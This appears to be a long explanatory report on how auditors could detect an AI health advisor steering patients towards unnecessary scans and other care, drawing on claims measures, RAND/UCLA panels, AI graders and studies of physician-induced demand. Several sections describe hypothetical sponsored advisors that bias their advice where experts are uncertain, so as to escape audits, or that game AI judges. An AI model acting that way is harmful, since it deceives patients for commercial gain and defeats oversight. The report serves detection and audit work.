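Suppose a second advisor's patients have unnecessary scans 20% of the time. The flagged share is also 20%, so a true difference of 5 points appears as 2.5. The difference shrinks by a factor of sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.5 here. An auditor who knew which scans were unnecessary would need about 900 scans per advisor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but with these flags she would need about 3,800. At the accuracy that Avoundjian and colleagues found, the factor is only 0.09, and a true difference of 10 points would appear as less than 1.

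Shrinkage can't create a difference between advisors, and an auditor who knows the error rates can correct for it. Differential error is more dangerous because it can create a difference. Suppose 15% of each advisor's scans were unnecessary, but the second advisor's patients had less complete records, so specificity was 87% for them instead of 90%. The second advisor's flag rate would then be 2.55 percentage points higher, about the same as if its unnecessary scans had really risen from 15% to 20%.

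### What moves the rates

Although individual flags contain many errors, a July 2026 study suggests that the rates reflect real differences in care. According to HealthDay (2026), researchers at the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies US internists, compared 7,089 doctors' scores on its knowledge test with the care of 898,365 Medicare patients. Among patients of the lowest-scoring quarter of doctors, 31.0% received at least one of 25 low-value services in a year, compared with 28.6% for the highest-scoring quarter. If the flags were only noise, the rates would not be related to scores on a separate test.

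The difference is small, though, at 0.6 percentage points for imaging (13.8% against 13.2%). The board also has an interest in showing that its test matters. An earlier study, *Analysis of Physician Variation in Provision of Low Value Services* (Schwartz, Jena and colleagues, 2018), found that the physician characteristics it measured predicted little of the variation between doctors. The two findings are compatible, since knowledge can have a real effect and still explain very little of that variation.

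The knowledge study supports the measures, but it complicates their use in auditing AI because it is also evidence that weaker medical knowledge can raise the score without any steering.

Financial incentives also seem to affect rates of low-value care. Schwartz's dissertation examines Medicare's Pioneer programme, which from 2012 rewarded groups of doctors and hospitals for keeping their patients' total costs down. In the first year, these groups modestly reduced low-value services compared with other providers, and the groups that had provided the most reduced them most. The dissertation also found that large provider organisations differed considerably in their use of low-value care and that the differences persisted from year to year, so the measures reflected something stable about the organisations.

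A high rate of low-value care alone is very weak evidence of steering. The veterans' hospitals in the Palo Alto study belong to a system that *Inappropriate Ordering of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2016) describes as having no financial incentives for overuse, yet the study's reviewers judged 59% of back MRIs inappropriate.

### When the advisor is an AI

A Medicare claim records that a patient had a scan and which doctor billed for it, but it has no field for whether the patient consulted a chatbot first. Advice that a patient ignores produces no claim, so claims data would contain little evidence of bias in an advisor whose users seldom follow its suggestions.

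An advisor's effect is hard to detect unless its users can be identified, because it is averaged with everyone else's care. Suppose one in ten back-pain patients in a region consults a sponsored chatbot, and it raises their chance of an early scan from 22% to 27%. That is a serious bias, but the regional rate rises only from 22% to 22.5%. In the Colla study, the middle half of regions already ranged from 20.1% to 25.0%.

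Claims data are more likely to reveal bias when the AI advises doctors. A hospital knows which of its doctors use a tool and when they started, and could link that information to their bills. An analyst could have sorted Practice Fusion's doctors by their software in much the same way. The hospital could then compare the change in flagged scans among those doctors with the change among colleagues who did not have the tool. However, the hospital may profit from the extra scans, and an outside auditor would need its cooperation.

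Published claims research is also slow. The Schwartz study appeared five years after the care it measured, and the knowledge study of July 2026 used test scores from 2022 and 2023. An insurer can analyze its own bills faster, but a developer can change a model's instructions in an afternoon. By the time a claims study appeared, the version that gave the advice might no longer be available for testing.

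Many low-value services have no claims measure. *Developing indicators for measuring low-value care* examined 824 Choosing Wisely recommendations from four countries and found that hospital claims could measure only 17 of them. Researchers also choose services on which the evidence is clear, whereas a careful sponsor would push a service on which the evidence is unclear, because the recommendation is hard to fault and no billing rule exists. The measures also omit much of what a chatbot recommends, such as an extra visit to a specialist "to be safe".

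The exclusions may be the measures' weakest point once AI also writes the medical record. Diagnosis coding was changing even before then. Flug and Lind (2017), in *Public reporting of MRI of the lumbar spine for low back pain*, studied 285,911 back MRIs from 2009 to 2014, after Medicare began publishing hospitals' rates of questionable scans. A growing share of the bills listed a condition that counts as a reason for the scan. The increase was similar in clinics, which the measure did not cover, so more thorough coding everywhere is a likelier explanation than hospitals gaming the measure. Either way, the measured rate can improve without any change in scanning.

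Marcotte, Schuttner and Liao (2020), in *Measuring low-value care*, warn that doctors may also choose codes to score better on a measure. For example, if a measure penalises antibiotics for bronchitis, doctors can record a different respiratory infection.

AI note-taking software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, could add to this drift without anyone intending it. Patients often mention tiredness, and a busy doctor treating a sore back may not write it down, but software that records everything may. If the tiredness is then coded on the bill, the Schwartz measure, as tested in the 2021 comparison, does not flag the scan. Suppose the measure would flag 600 of 1,000 back scans, and the new notes add such a code to 60 of those 600. The flagged rate falls from 60% to 54%, although no patient's care has changed. If one company's product both recommends scans and drafts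 the notes, that fall could hide an equally large bias towards unnecessary scans.

An auditor can guard against this by also using measures that need few or no diagnosis codes, such as prostate cancer tests in men over 75. When the US changed its diagnosis coding system in 2015, Mafi and colleagues repeated their analysis on eight measures that did not use diagnosis codes to excuse a service, and found similar trends. If back imaging appeared to improve after a hospital introduced an AI tool but the age-based measures stayed flat, the auditor should suspect a change in the notes before concluding that the tool reduced unnecessary imaging. But this check works only for services that can be defined by age or timing, which excludes back imaging.

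The measures' billing rules are also useful without claims data. The narrow back-pain measure effectively describes a patient who does not need a scan, with new pain that is less than six weeks old and none of 13 listed problems. An auditor can present a test patient who fits this description to an AI advisor and see its advice directly, including advice that a real patient would have ignored.

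## Expert appropriateness ratings and their errors

A patient with new back pain and no red flags is an easy test case because guidelines agree that she does not need a scan. To test an AI advisor on harder cases, an auditor needs someone to decide in advance what care each patient should have. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a panel of doctors does this by rating how appropriate care would be for hundreds of precisely described patients.

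Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the method in the 1980s. They wanted to know whether regions that performed an operation more often also performed it more often on the wrong patients. *Appropriateness criteria* (Shekelle, 2008), an editorial for cardiologists, reports that the researchers first hoped to determine which operations were appropriate from published research alone. But when they reviewed the literature on six procedures, they found that it left out too many kinds of patients, so they turned to doctors' judgement to fill the gaps.

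### How a panel rates a procedure

*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the method's steps. The research team first reviews the evidence on a procedure's benefits and risks, which takes at least six months if no earlier review exists. The team gives randomised trials the most weight but includes weaker studies where there are no trials.

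Experienced clinicians write a list of patient scenarios. Each scenario specifies symptoms, medical history and test results in enough detail that the same rating should apply to every patient who fits it. One scenario for heart surgery describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two arteries, a weakened heart, a very abnormal stress test and low to moderate surgical risk. The lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

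The panel usually has nine members from several specialties. Each member works alone at home and rates every scenario from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the expected benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the member cannot judge. Members must ignore cost and imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital.

The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member sees the spread of everyone's ratings next to their own, discusses the scenarios that divided the panel, and rates them all again. The moderator tries to clear up misunderstandings but doesn't push the panel to agree. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, a RAND study of changes between the two rounds, found that agreement increased. Most labels stayed the same, and those that changed tended to go from equivocal to definite.

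The final label depends on the median rating and on how far the panel disagrees. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure appropriate for that scenario, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. If the panel disagrees, the label is "uncertain" whatever the median. For a nine-member panel, disagreement usually means at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9. Here is how the rule would work with some invented ratings for a back MRI:

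| Patient | Nine ratings | Median | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of pain, no red flags | 1 1 1 2 2 2 3 3 5 | 2 | Inappropriate |
| Six weeks of pain, tingling down one leg | 3 4 4 5 5 6 6 7 7 | 5 | Uncertain |
| Three months of pain, physiotherapy has failed | 2 2 3 5 7 7 8 8 9 | 7 | Uncertain (disagreement) |
| New pain, history of cancer | 7 8 8 8 9 9 9 9 9 | 9 | Appropriate |

If the panellist who gave the physiotherapy patient a 3 had given her a 4, her MRI would have been classed as appropriate. RAND researchers also tried a looser definition of disagreement, which required only one rating at each end of the scale and would still have kept her scan in the uncertain group. The size of that group therefore depends partly on how researchers define disagreement.

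In an optional third round, the panel identifies necessary services, which a doctor would be wrong not to offer. An auditor needs to test some of these too, because otherwise an advisor that never suggested a scan would get a perfect score.

Choosing Wisely lists are much simpler. They list services to avoid, sometimes with a condition such as "without red flags", and don't cover other services or patients. An auditor can use such a list to fault a recommendation but not to show that one is appropriate. The American College of Radiology, the professional society of US radiologists, uses a method more like RAND's. It rates imaging tests for specific scenarios on the same 1-to-9 scale and labels them "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate". When its experts disagree, it publishes a rating of 5 and notes the disagreement. An auditor could use these ratings to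 test advice about scans, but they don't cover drugs, operations or specialist visits.

According to *Appropriateness criteria*, single-specialty panels rate procedures as more appropriate than mixed panels do.

### Three panels rate the same patients

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested how much the result depends on who sits on the panel. They studied hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or by widening an artery. For each procedure, they formed three nine-member panels by stratified random sampling from experts nominated by specialty societies. The three panels independently rated the same scenarios.

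Pairs of expert panels rating heart procedures agreed on whether a procedure was inappropriate in 94 to 96% of scenarios, compared with 70 to 88% for hysterectomy. Fitch and colleagues link the difference to the much stronger evidence for the heart procedures.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If two panels each called 5% of scenarios inappropriate at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both would call nearly everything acceptable. Researchers therefore use kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa for overuse was 0.52 for the heart procedures and 0.51 for hysterectomy, values researchers usually call moderate. Kappa for underuse of the heart procedures was 0.83. The panels therefore agreed much better on who needed a procedure than on who should not have had it.

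Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had had the procedures. The share of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, so an auditor's estimate of overuse could double if she drew different experts from the same list. They concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not by themselves direct an individual's care.

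Shekelle (2001), in *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to identify the overuse*, used the three panels' ratings to estimate sensitivity and specificity without knowing which operations were truly unnecessary. If two panels call an operation justified and a third calls it inappropriate, the third is probably wrong. The paper used maximum likelihood to find the error rates that best explain the observed ratings. For overuse of the heart procedures, sensitivity was 68% and specificity was 99%. For overuse of hysterectomy, they were 89% and 86%.

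Comparing panels cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Panellists who trained in the same profession and read the same literature review could easily share some mistakes, so the true error rates may be higher than those estimated by comparing panels.

### Phelps's objection

In 1993, before these estimates existed, the economist Charles Phelps argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that misclassification alone could produce a high apparent rate of inappropriate care. If 1,000 operations were all justified, criteria with a specificity of 90% would still label 100 of them inappropriate, and someone could report that one operation in ten was unnecessary.

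To correct for such errors, an auditor can solve the earlier equation for the flagged share of scans, which gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the criteria label 20% of operations inappropriate, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the true rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 14.3%. Of 1,000 operations, about 143 are inappropriate, and the criteria correctly label 114 of them. They also mislabel 86 of the 857 appropriate operations, for a total of 200 labeled inappropriate.

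The trouble is that nobody knows the specificity exactly. The next table shows the true rate for the same observed rate of 20% under different assumptions:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23.1% | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| 85% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a specificity of 80%, every flagged operation is a justified one that was misjudged. Below 80%, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one of the assumed numbers must be wrong. Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here because most operations are justified, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

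Real figures can also fall sharply when corrected for rating errors. In October 1993, New York's health commissioner, Mark Chassin, told a Senate Finance Committee hearing that a RAND study had found 16% of hysterectomies inappropriate in a group of health plans (*Medical Practice Patterns and Appropriateness of Care*, 1994). With the sensitivity and specificity that Shekelle later estimated, the true rate would be 2.7%. It would be below zero at the low end of the 95% confidence interval for specificity (83%) and 6.4% at the high end (89%). These calculations are rough, because Shekelle's error rates come from other panels, but they suggest that most of the 16% could have been error.

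Chassin also cited a figure of 14% for bypass surgery, which correction raises to about 19%. For the heart procedures, specificity was high enough that the criteria produced few false flags, but they missed about a third of the unnecessary operations. Shekelle likewise concluded that earlier research in general had overestimated the overuse of hysterectomy and underestimated that of the heart procedures. Phelps's objection was therefore serious for hysterectomy but not for heart surgery.

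### The defenders' reply

Chassin, who had spent nine years at RAND, told the senators that only 2% of New York's bypass operations were inappropriate. The committee's chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, replied, "Two percent, plus or minus 5." Chassin admitted that there was no gold standard but maintained that doctors could reliably identify the clearest cases. Shekelle's later estimates partly support him. They put the true rate at about 1.5%, with a range from zero to 2.9% when the specificity is varied across its confidence interval. That range is narrower than the one Moynihan joked about, but it doesn't rule out a rate of zero.

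Chassin also said that he did not count decisions on which reasonable doctors disagree. These belong in the uncertain category, so that an operation is not rated inappropriate on a split vote. This should reduce the false flags that worried Phelps.

*Appropriateness criteria* also defends the ratings by comparing them with a test that doctors already rely on. The kappa is roughly 0.5 for overuse and 0.53 for doctors reading X-ray images of the heart's arteries. The comparison is fair for a cardiologist, who can weigh the rating against everything else she knows about a patient, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to accuse a company of bias.

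The editorial also describes studies of patient outcomes. One followed people whom the criteria had identified as candidates for a heart procedure. Of those who received only drugs, 16.7% died within a year, compared with 9.7% of those who had bypass surgery. The patients were not randomised, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. More importantly for an auditor, all the outcome studies in the editorial concern patients who missed a procedure they should have had. These studies support the label "appropriate", but an auditor who accuses an advisor of overuse relies on the label "inappropriate".

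### Rating the advice itself

Researchers have mostly applied a panel's criteria to operations that had already happened, using each patient's records to decide which scenario the patient fitted. A missing test result could lead them to the wrong scenario. An auditor who writes her own test patients can skip this step, because the panel has already rated the service for the exact patient she describes. She can score the advisor's reply within seconds, before anyone has had a scan.

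The auditor has to adapt the scenarios for patients because panels write them for doctors. A patient is unlikely to tell a chatbot how much blood her heart pumps with each beat, and if the message leaves that out, the advisor is judging a different case from the one the panel rated. For a patient-facing advisor, the auditor should use scenarios that depend on things patients know, or let the test patient supply the details when asked.

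An auditor can reduce the panel's own errors by convening more than one panel. At the error rates for hysterectomy, a single panel wrongly judges 14% of justified operations inappropriate. If three panels erred independently, at least two would misjudge the same justified operation about 5% of the time, and all three only 0.3% of the time. Requiring all three to agree would also lower sensitivity from 89% to about 70%. The auditor can accept that loss because she chooses the test patients and can leave out those on whom the panels differ. Real panels share some of their mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

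### Steering inside the uncertain band

However, leaving out those patients also removes the ones for whom steering is hardest to detect. In a scenario rated uncertain, an advisor can recommend the service or not without breaking a rule. A company that wanted to sell more scans without getting caught could bias its advice in just those scenarios.

Suppose an auditor sends 300 back-pain scenarios to a neutral advisor and a steered one, with these results:

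| Panel's label for the scan | Scenarios | Neutral advisor suggests a scan | Steered advisor suggests a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 100 | 40 | 65 |
| Appropriate | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Total | 300 | 136 | 161 |

The steered advisor suggests 25 more scans, none of them inappropriate. These scans increase the total, so the inappropriate share of all its suggested scans falls from 2.9% to 2.5%, and a company could truthfully advertise the lower figure.

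The auditor can find this bias by comparing how often the two advisors suggest scans within the uncertain band. She can also use the panel's median ratings instead of the three labels, and find the rating at which each advisor becomes more likely than not to suggest a scan. If that rating is 6 for the neutral advisor and 4 for the other, the second has a lower threshold for suggesting scans. Neither comparison shows that the additional scans were unnecessary, because the panel was uncertain about those cases and an honest advisor that had become more cautious would produce the same numbers.

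New products are especially likely to fall into this band, because panels have little evidence on them. Chassin told the senators that new tests typically prove useful in a small group of patients and then spread to many others. He gave the example of CT scanners, which transformed the care of head injuries. Doctors were soon also using them for dizziness and vague confusion. A company launching a new test has the most to gain from this spread, and its AI advisor would break few rules by encouraging it.

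An advisor can steer patients even among services that a panel rates appropriate. John Wennberg, who studies regional differences in medical care, told the same hearing about men with severe symptoms from an enlarged prostate. All of them qualified for surgery under appropriateness criteria, but when doctors explained the options and risks, nearly 80% chose to wait. Surgery rates fell by about half at two health plans that introduced these discussions. An advisor that recommended surgery to all these men and barely mentioned waiting would score perfectly against a panel's ratings. To detect this steering, the auditor has to check which alternatives the advisor mentions and how it describes their risks.

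Panels can also rate low-value care as appropriate because they ignore cost. Low-value care includes services whose benefit is too small to justify the money. Phelps, who also testified at the hearing, gave the example of a cholesterol drug that cost about $1,700 for each additional year of healthy life in older male heart attack survivors and about $1.5 million in younger women at low risk. A panel could call the drug appropriate for the women if its benefits clearly exceeded its harms, even if those benefits were small.

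### Turning guidelines into automatic tests

Convening panels is slow, and Fitch and colleagues say that more than 2,000 scenarios are hard to manage. AI systems can now write far more test cases. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google started from 436 articles in BMJ Best Practice, an online reference for clinicians. Google's Gemini model extracted the recommended tests and converted the treatment advice into decision trees, which branch according to factors such as severity, other illnesses and response to earlier treatment. Gemini then wrote patient cases to fit particular branches, and automated checks compared each case with the source. The US articles alone yielded 32,621 cases, from which the researchers drew a main test of 3,200.

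A second AI model graded the answers on a four-point scale, from a major deviation (1) to adherent or acceptable (4). The scale is a poor fit for an audit of overuse because it classes "ordering a test too early" as a minor deviation, suboptimal but safe, and a clinically significant omission as a moderate one. A company could therefore raise its advisor's score by having it recommend more tests, if these prevented some omissions and lowered the score only slightly when they were needless. Bergamaschi and colleagues also tested nine primary care doctors, who lost marks largely for omissions. The researchers point out that doctors in practice often spread tests over several visits and ration those unlikely to help.

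Unlike a panel's ratings, the cases don't show how many experts disagreed. Where evidence is limited, BMJ Best Practice gives expert opinion, so a test of uncertain appropriateness can appear in the answer key as if the question were settled. An auditor looking for steering where appropriateness is uncertain would need to add information about expert disagreement.

Guidance also differs between countries. The researchers wrote 731 pairs of cases on which the US and international editions disagree, and the models scored 11 percentage points higher on average when the right answer came from the US edition. An honest advisor that gave American advice to a British patient could therefore look biased towards certain services. To avoid this false positive, the auditor should mark each answer against guidance from the patient's country.

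### AI judges

When an audit includes thousands of conversations, researchers increasingly use a language model to read them. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared their AI grader with physicians on 200 management plans written by AI. It gave exactly the same score on 178 of them, or 89%. As with the RAND panels, some of that agreement could occur just because most cases received the same score. If the physicians had given 160 of the plans the top score, a grader that gave every plan the top score would have matched them on 80%. Overall agreement therefore doesn't measure how often the grader notices a needless test, which an auditor needs to know.

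Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies that used AI judges in healthcare. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with human experts was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. Physicians did not agree with each other much more on the complex tasks. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test that used ratings from 262 physicians, agreement between the AI judge and physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and agreement among the physicians from 0.57 to 0.73. A better judge would still face this limit, because physicians do not share a single opinion for it to match.

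AI judges have some known biases that would favour an advisor that recommends too much care. For example, they tend to give longer answers higher scores, and an advisor that lists more tests writes longer answers. Only one of the 49 studies checked for this, and 36 did no bias testing at all. None examined whether a judge's scores stayed stable over time, which matters in a long audit because the effect of an update to the judge could be mistaken for a change in the advisor.

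A judge may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the system it grades. Li and colleagues warn that this happens when models are trained on the same data, and that standard agreement statistics can't distinguish accurate grading from shared ignorance. In the Google study, Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. The comparison with physicians offers some protection, but only against mistakes the physicians noticed. If a model has learned from medical texts that everyone with back pain gets a scan, a judge from the same family may not mark that advice as wrong.

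An auditor can measure a judge's error rates directly by planting unnecessary services in answers. She takes answers that a panel considers sound, adds an unnecessary MRI to half of them and a harmless sentence of the same length to the rest, and counts how many of each the judge marks down. From these counts she can calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and put them into the correction formula.

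She can also simplify the judge's task by asking only whether the reply suggested an MRI and how firmly, rather than whether the advice was appropriate. She can then look up the panel's rating for that patient, so that the medical judgement comes from doctors who rated the patient before the advisor replied. The simpler task is closer to the structured tasks on which AI judges agree well with people, and a human can check a sample of the results in a few minutes.

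## Natural experiments on supplier-induced demand

An expert panel can judge whether a patient should have a scan, but not whether money influenced the advice to have one. Economists have tried to detect that influence without deciding which services were necessary. They look for natural experiments, which are events outside the researchers' control that change what some doctors earn but not what their patients need. If those doctors then provide more of a profitable service, money is the likely reason.

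*Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014), a review of this research, uses the economist Thomas McGuire's strict definition, under which a physician induces demand by influencing a patient's choice against the physician's own view of the patient's best interests. A surgeon who sincerely overrates surgery does not meet this definition. Researchers can't observe what a surgeon believes, so they have to infer inducement from how treatment changes with incentives.

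### More surgeons, more operations

The earliest tests compared places with different numbers of doctors. If a town gains surgeons, each one has fewer patients and earns less, so a surgeon willing to talk patients into operations has more reason to do it. *Supplier-Induced Demand* (Evans, 1974) cited Canadian and American evidence that 10% more physicians brought roughly 8% more services. Victor Fuchs (1978) reported that 10% more surgeons led to 3% more operations.

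A simple correlation between the number of surgeons in an area and the number of operations is weak evidence of inducement, because surgeons choose where to work. A town with many well-insured retired people with worn hips will attract surgeons and have many operations, even if every surgeon there gives honest advice. Having more surgeons also shortens waits, so some people who would have put up with a bad knee decide to have it treated.

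Fuchs tried to get around this with two-stage least squares. He first predicted the number of surgeons in each area from characteristics, called instruments, that should attract surgeons but not affect residents' demand for surgery. One instrument was hotel receipts, because surgeons may like to live in places that tourists visit. He then compared operation rates with the predicted number of surgeons instead of the actual number. In 1986 Cromwell and Mitchell used a similar method on smaller areas and found that 10% more surgeons led to 1.3% more elective surgery.

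The results are reliable only if the instruments are valid. If residents of pleasant towns also have better insurance, those towns will have more surgeons and more operations for reasons unrelated to the surgeons' advice.

### Obstetricians who seemed to cause births

*Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) tested the standard method for detecting supplier-induced demand by applying it to obstetricians and the number of births. Obstetricians may be able to talk women into caesareans, but they have almost no influence over the number of births, because women are usually already pregnant by the time they consult one. A sound method should have produced an estimate close to zero, but the standard method indicated that obstetricians induce births.

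Statisticians call this a placebo test. The researcher runs the analysis on an outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect. If the analysis still finds an effect, something else must be producing it.

Dranove and Wehner traced the false result to at least two faults. One was that the first stage was "not identified", meaning that the instruments did not separate differences in the supply of obstetricians from differences in demand. For example, a suburb with good schools may attract both obstetricians and couples who plan to have children. The predicted number of obstetricians then partly measures how many residents want babies.

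The other fault was border crossing, when patients live in one area and receive care in another. Suppose women from each of two neighbouring counties have 1,000 babies a year, but only one county has a maternity hospital, and 300 women travel to it from the other. If an analyst counts births by where they take place, the county with the hospital has 1,300 and the other has 700. The county with the obstetricians has nearly twice as many births because women travel there, not because the obstetricians induced demand.

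Both faults could also affect studies of surgery, so the extra operations that Fuchs found may be just as spurious as the extra births. The failed test removes evidence that surgeons induce demand, but it provides no evidence that they don't. An analyst also cannot correct the surgical estimate by subtracting the false effect on births, because surgical patients may cross borders more or less often than pregnant women do.

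### Fewer births, more caesareans

*Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1994) uses a change outside obstetricians' control, the 13.5% fall in the US birth rate between 1970 and 1982. Obstetricians earned about half their income from pregnancy and childbirth, and they earned more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth. In 1989 the average charges were $2,053 for a caesarean and $1,492 for a vaginal birth, and the percentage gap had been similar in the late 1970s. A caesarean also often takes less of the doctor's time. An obstetrician with fewer births could therefore recover some income by delivering a larger share of them by caesarean.

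Gruber and Owings set this out in a small model. The doctor values income but dislikes inducing demand, because of conscience or the risk to his reputation. He increases the pressure on patients until

value of an extra dollar × extra income from more pressure = discomfort from more pressure

When births fall, the doctor earns less, so an extra dollar is worth more to him. He also has fewer patients to pressure, so his total discomfort is lower and pressuring each patient a little more bothers him less. Both changes lead him to pressure each patient more, and the share of caesareans rises.

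The national figures fit this prediction but are not enough to test it. Caesareans made up 5.5% of births in 1970, and that share rose by more than 240% over the next 12 years, but over the same period hospitals were introducing electronic fetal monitors and doctors were worrying more about lawsuits. Gruber and Owings therefore compared changes between states. In North Carolina, for example, the birth rate fell until 1976 and then levelled off. In Kansas it fell faster but recovered, and by 1982 it was above its 1970 level.

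An analysis of hospital records from more than 250,000 births found that a 10% fall in a state's birth rate was associated with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in its caesarean rate. The analysis controlled for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. It also adjusted for the mother's age, race, marital status and previous caesareans, and for the type and size of hospital.

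That effect is small compared with the overall growth in caesareans. The falling birth rate accounts for 16% of the rise in first-time caesareans, or 32% if the growing number of obstetricians per birth also counts as financial pressure. The extra caesareans also replaced little of the obstetricians' lost income. A 10% fall in births cut an obstetrician's income by about 5%. With a typical 168 births a year, one more caesarean per 100 births meant 1.68 more operations, worth $943 at 1989 prices, or about 0.5% of average income. Johnson points out that obstetricians may also have made up income in other ways.

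The differences between insurance groups make the financial explanation more convincing. From 1977 the records included each patient's expected method of payment. A 10% fall in the birth rate was associated with a rise in the caesarean rate of 1.15 percentage points among privately insured women, but only 0.65 points among uninsured women, who often could not pay the bill. A change in medical fashion would not obviously produce this difference. However, the evidence for the difference is fragile, because it was statistically significant only when Gruber and Owings tested the two insurance groups separately.

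They also checked whether the remaining births had become riskier. Adjusting for birth weight, newborn deaths and the share of first births barely changed the result. Diagnoses of fetal distress did rise where birth rates fell, which could mean that births were riskier or that doctors were recording the diagnosis to justify caesareans they wanted to do. Claims measures of low-value care have the same coding problem.

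Some doubts remain because Gruber and Owings had no state figures on mothers' employment, which was changing at the same time and could have affected both the number of births and the demand for planned deliveries. The birth rate had also fallen sharply in the early 1960s without a large rise in caesareans. Gruber and Owings suggest that incentives interact with technology, such as fetal monitors, so the same loss of income may have a large effect in one decade and none in another.

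### Doctors with scanners and doctors with new fees

Doctors have a more direct incentive when they send patients to facilities they own, a practice called self-referral. *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending* (Baker, 2010) followed orthopaedic surgeons and neurologists who began billing Medicare for MRI scans between 1999 and 2005. After the orthopaedic surgeons began billing, the number of scans within 30 days of a patient's first visit rose by about 38%, and spending on other care for these patients also rose.

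The increase is large, but these doctors chose when to get a scanner. A practice that expects more knee injuries has a good reason to buy one and would have ordered more scans anyway. Convenience may also matter, because a patient who would have put off a trip to the hospital may accept a scan at the practice, and some of those scans will be useful.

Medicare, which adjusts doctors' fees for local costs, created a cleaner test in 1997 when it merged 210 payment areas into 89. When a rural county joined the same area as a city, the county's doctors usually got higher fees and the city's doctors got lower ones, although neither group's patients had changed. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) found that a 2% rise in fees led on average to 3% more care. The effect was too small to distinguish from zero in the first two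 years and strongest in the third and fourth.

Relatively elective services, such as cataract surgery, made up only a third of all care but accounted for about two-thirds of the response. Dialysis and cancer treatment barely changed. Doctors can't easily find more patients with failing kidneys, but they can offer cataract surgery to more of the many older people with a slightly cloudy lens. Among patients with heart disease, the extra care had no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks, though the estimates were imprecise.

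Obstetricians did more caesareans when they lost income, while Medicare's doctors provided more care when their fees rose. Economists distinguish two effects that can explain both responses. Losing income makes every dollar matter more to doctors, which encourages them to induce more demand (the income effect). A higher fee makes the service itself more profitable (the substitution effect). When an insurer cuts a fee, the two effects work in opposite directions, and either can be larger. Johnson cites a study of chest surgeons who increased their volume after Medicare cut their fees and recouped 70% of the loss. Because the effects can also cancel out, a study that finds no change in volume after a fee change does not show that doctors ignore money.

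Johnson also warns that a response to fees does not prove inducement under McGuire's definition, because a seller with perfectly informed customers would also offer more of whatever pays best. Evidence about patients' knowledge helps distinguish these explanations. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2013) found that mothers who were doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers who were not.

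Even a good natural experiment can mislead if something else changes at the same time. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1998), in *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity*, found more caesareans where Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid a larger premium for them. A replication with the same data, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, found that other trends over the same period explained much of the effect. The remaining effect was a rise of about one percentage point in the caesarean rate for each additional $1,000 in the fee.

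### Choosing an event for an AI advisor

The better studies identify induced demand from a change in the advisor's incentive that is unrelated to patients' needs. In *Mind the information gap*, a study of births in Taiwan, Ma, Norton and Lee add that the treatments must be substitutes that earn different amounts. AI advisors often face such a choice, such as whether to tell a patient with back pain to have an MRI or to wait two weeks.

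Several events could change an AI company's incentives:

| Event | What changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising starts | The company earns money from sellers of care | Sellers may choose a time when demand is already rising |
| A new sponsor signs up | One service becomes more valuable to the company | The contract may be secret |
| A hospital group buys the company | The owner earns a fee when patients take the advice | The new owner may also change staff and medical guidelines |
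| A new model replaces the old one | The advice may change | The incentive may not have changed at all |

A model update is the weakest of these events because it gives the auditor only a date on which the advice could have changed. She also needs evidence that someone's incentive changed at the same time.

In November 2026, WebMD Ignite began running a medical centre's cardiology ad campaign in ChatGPT, creating something close to a natural experiment for auditors. An auditor could write messages from patients with mild palpitations, varying only the city they mention, and compare the medical centre's city with others before and after the campaign began. If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads do not influence answers, suggestions to see a cardiologist should not rise more in that city than elsewhere.

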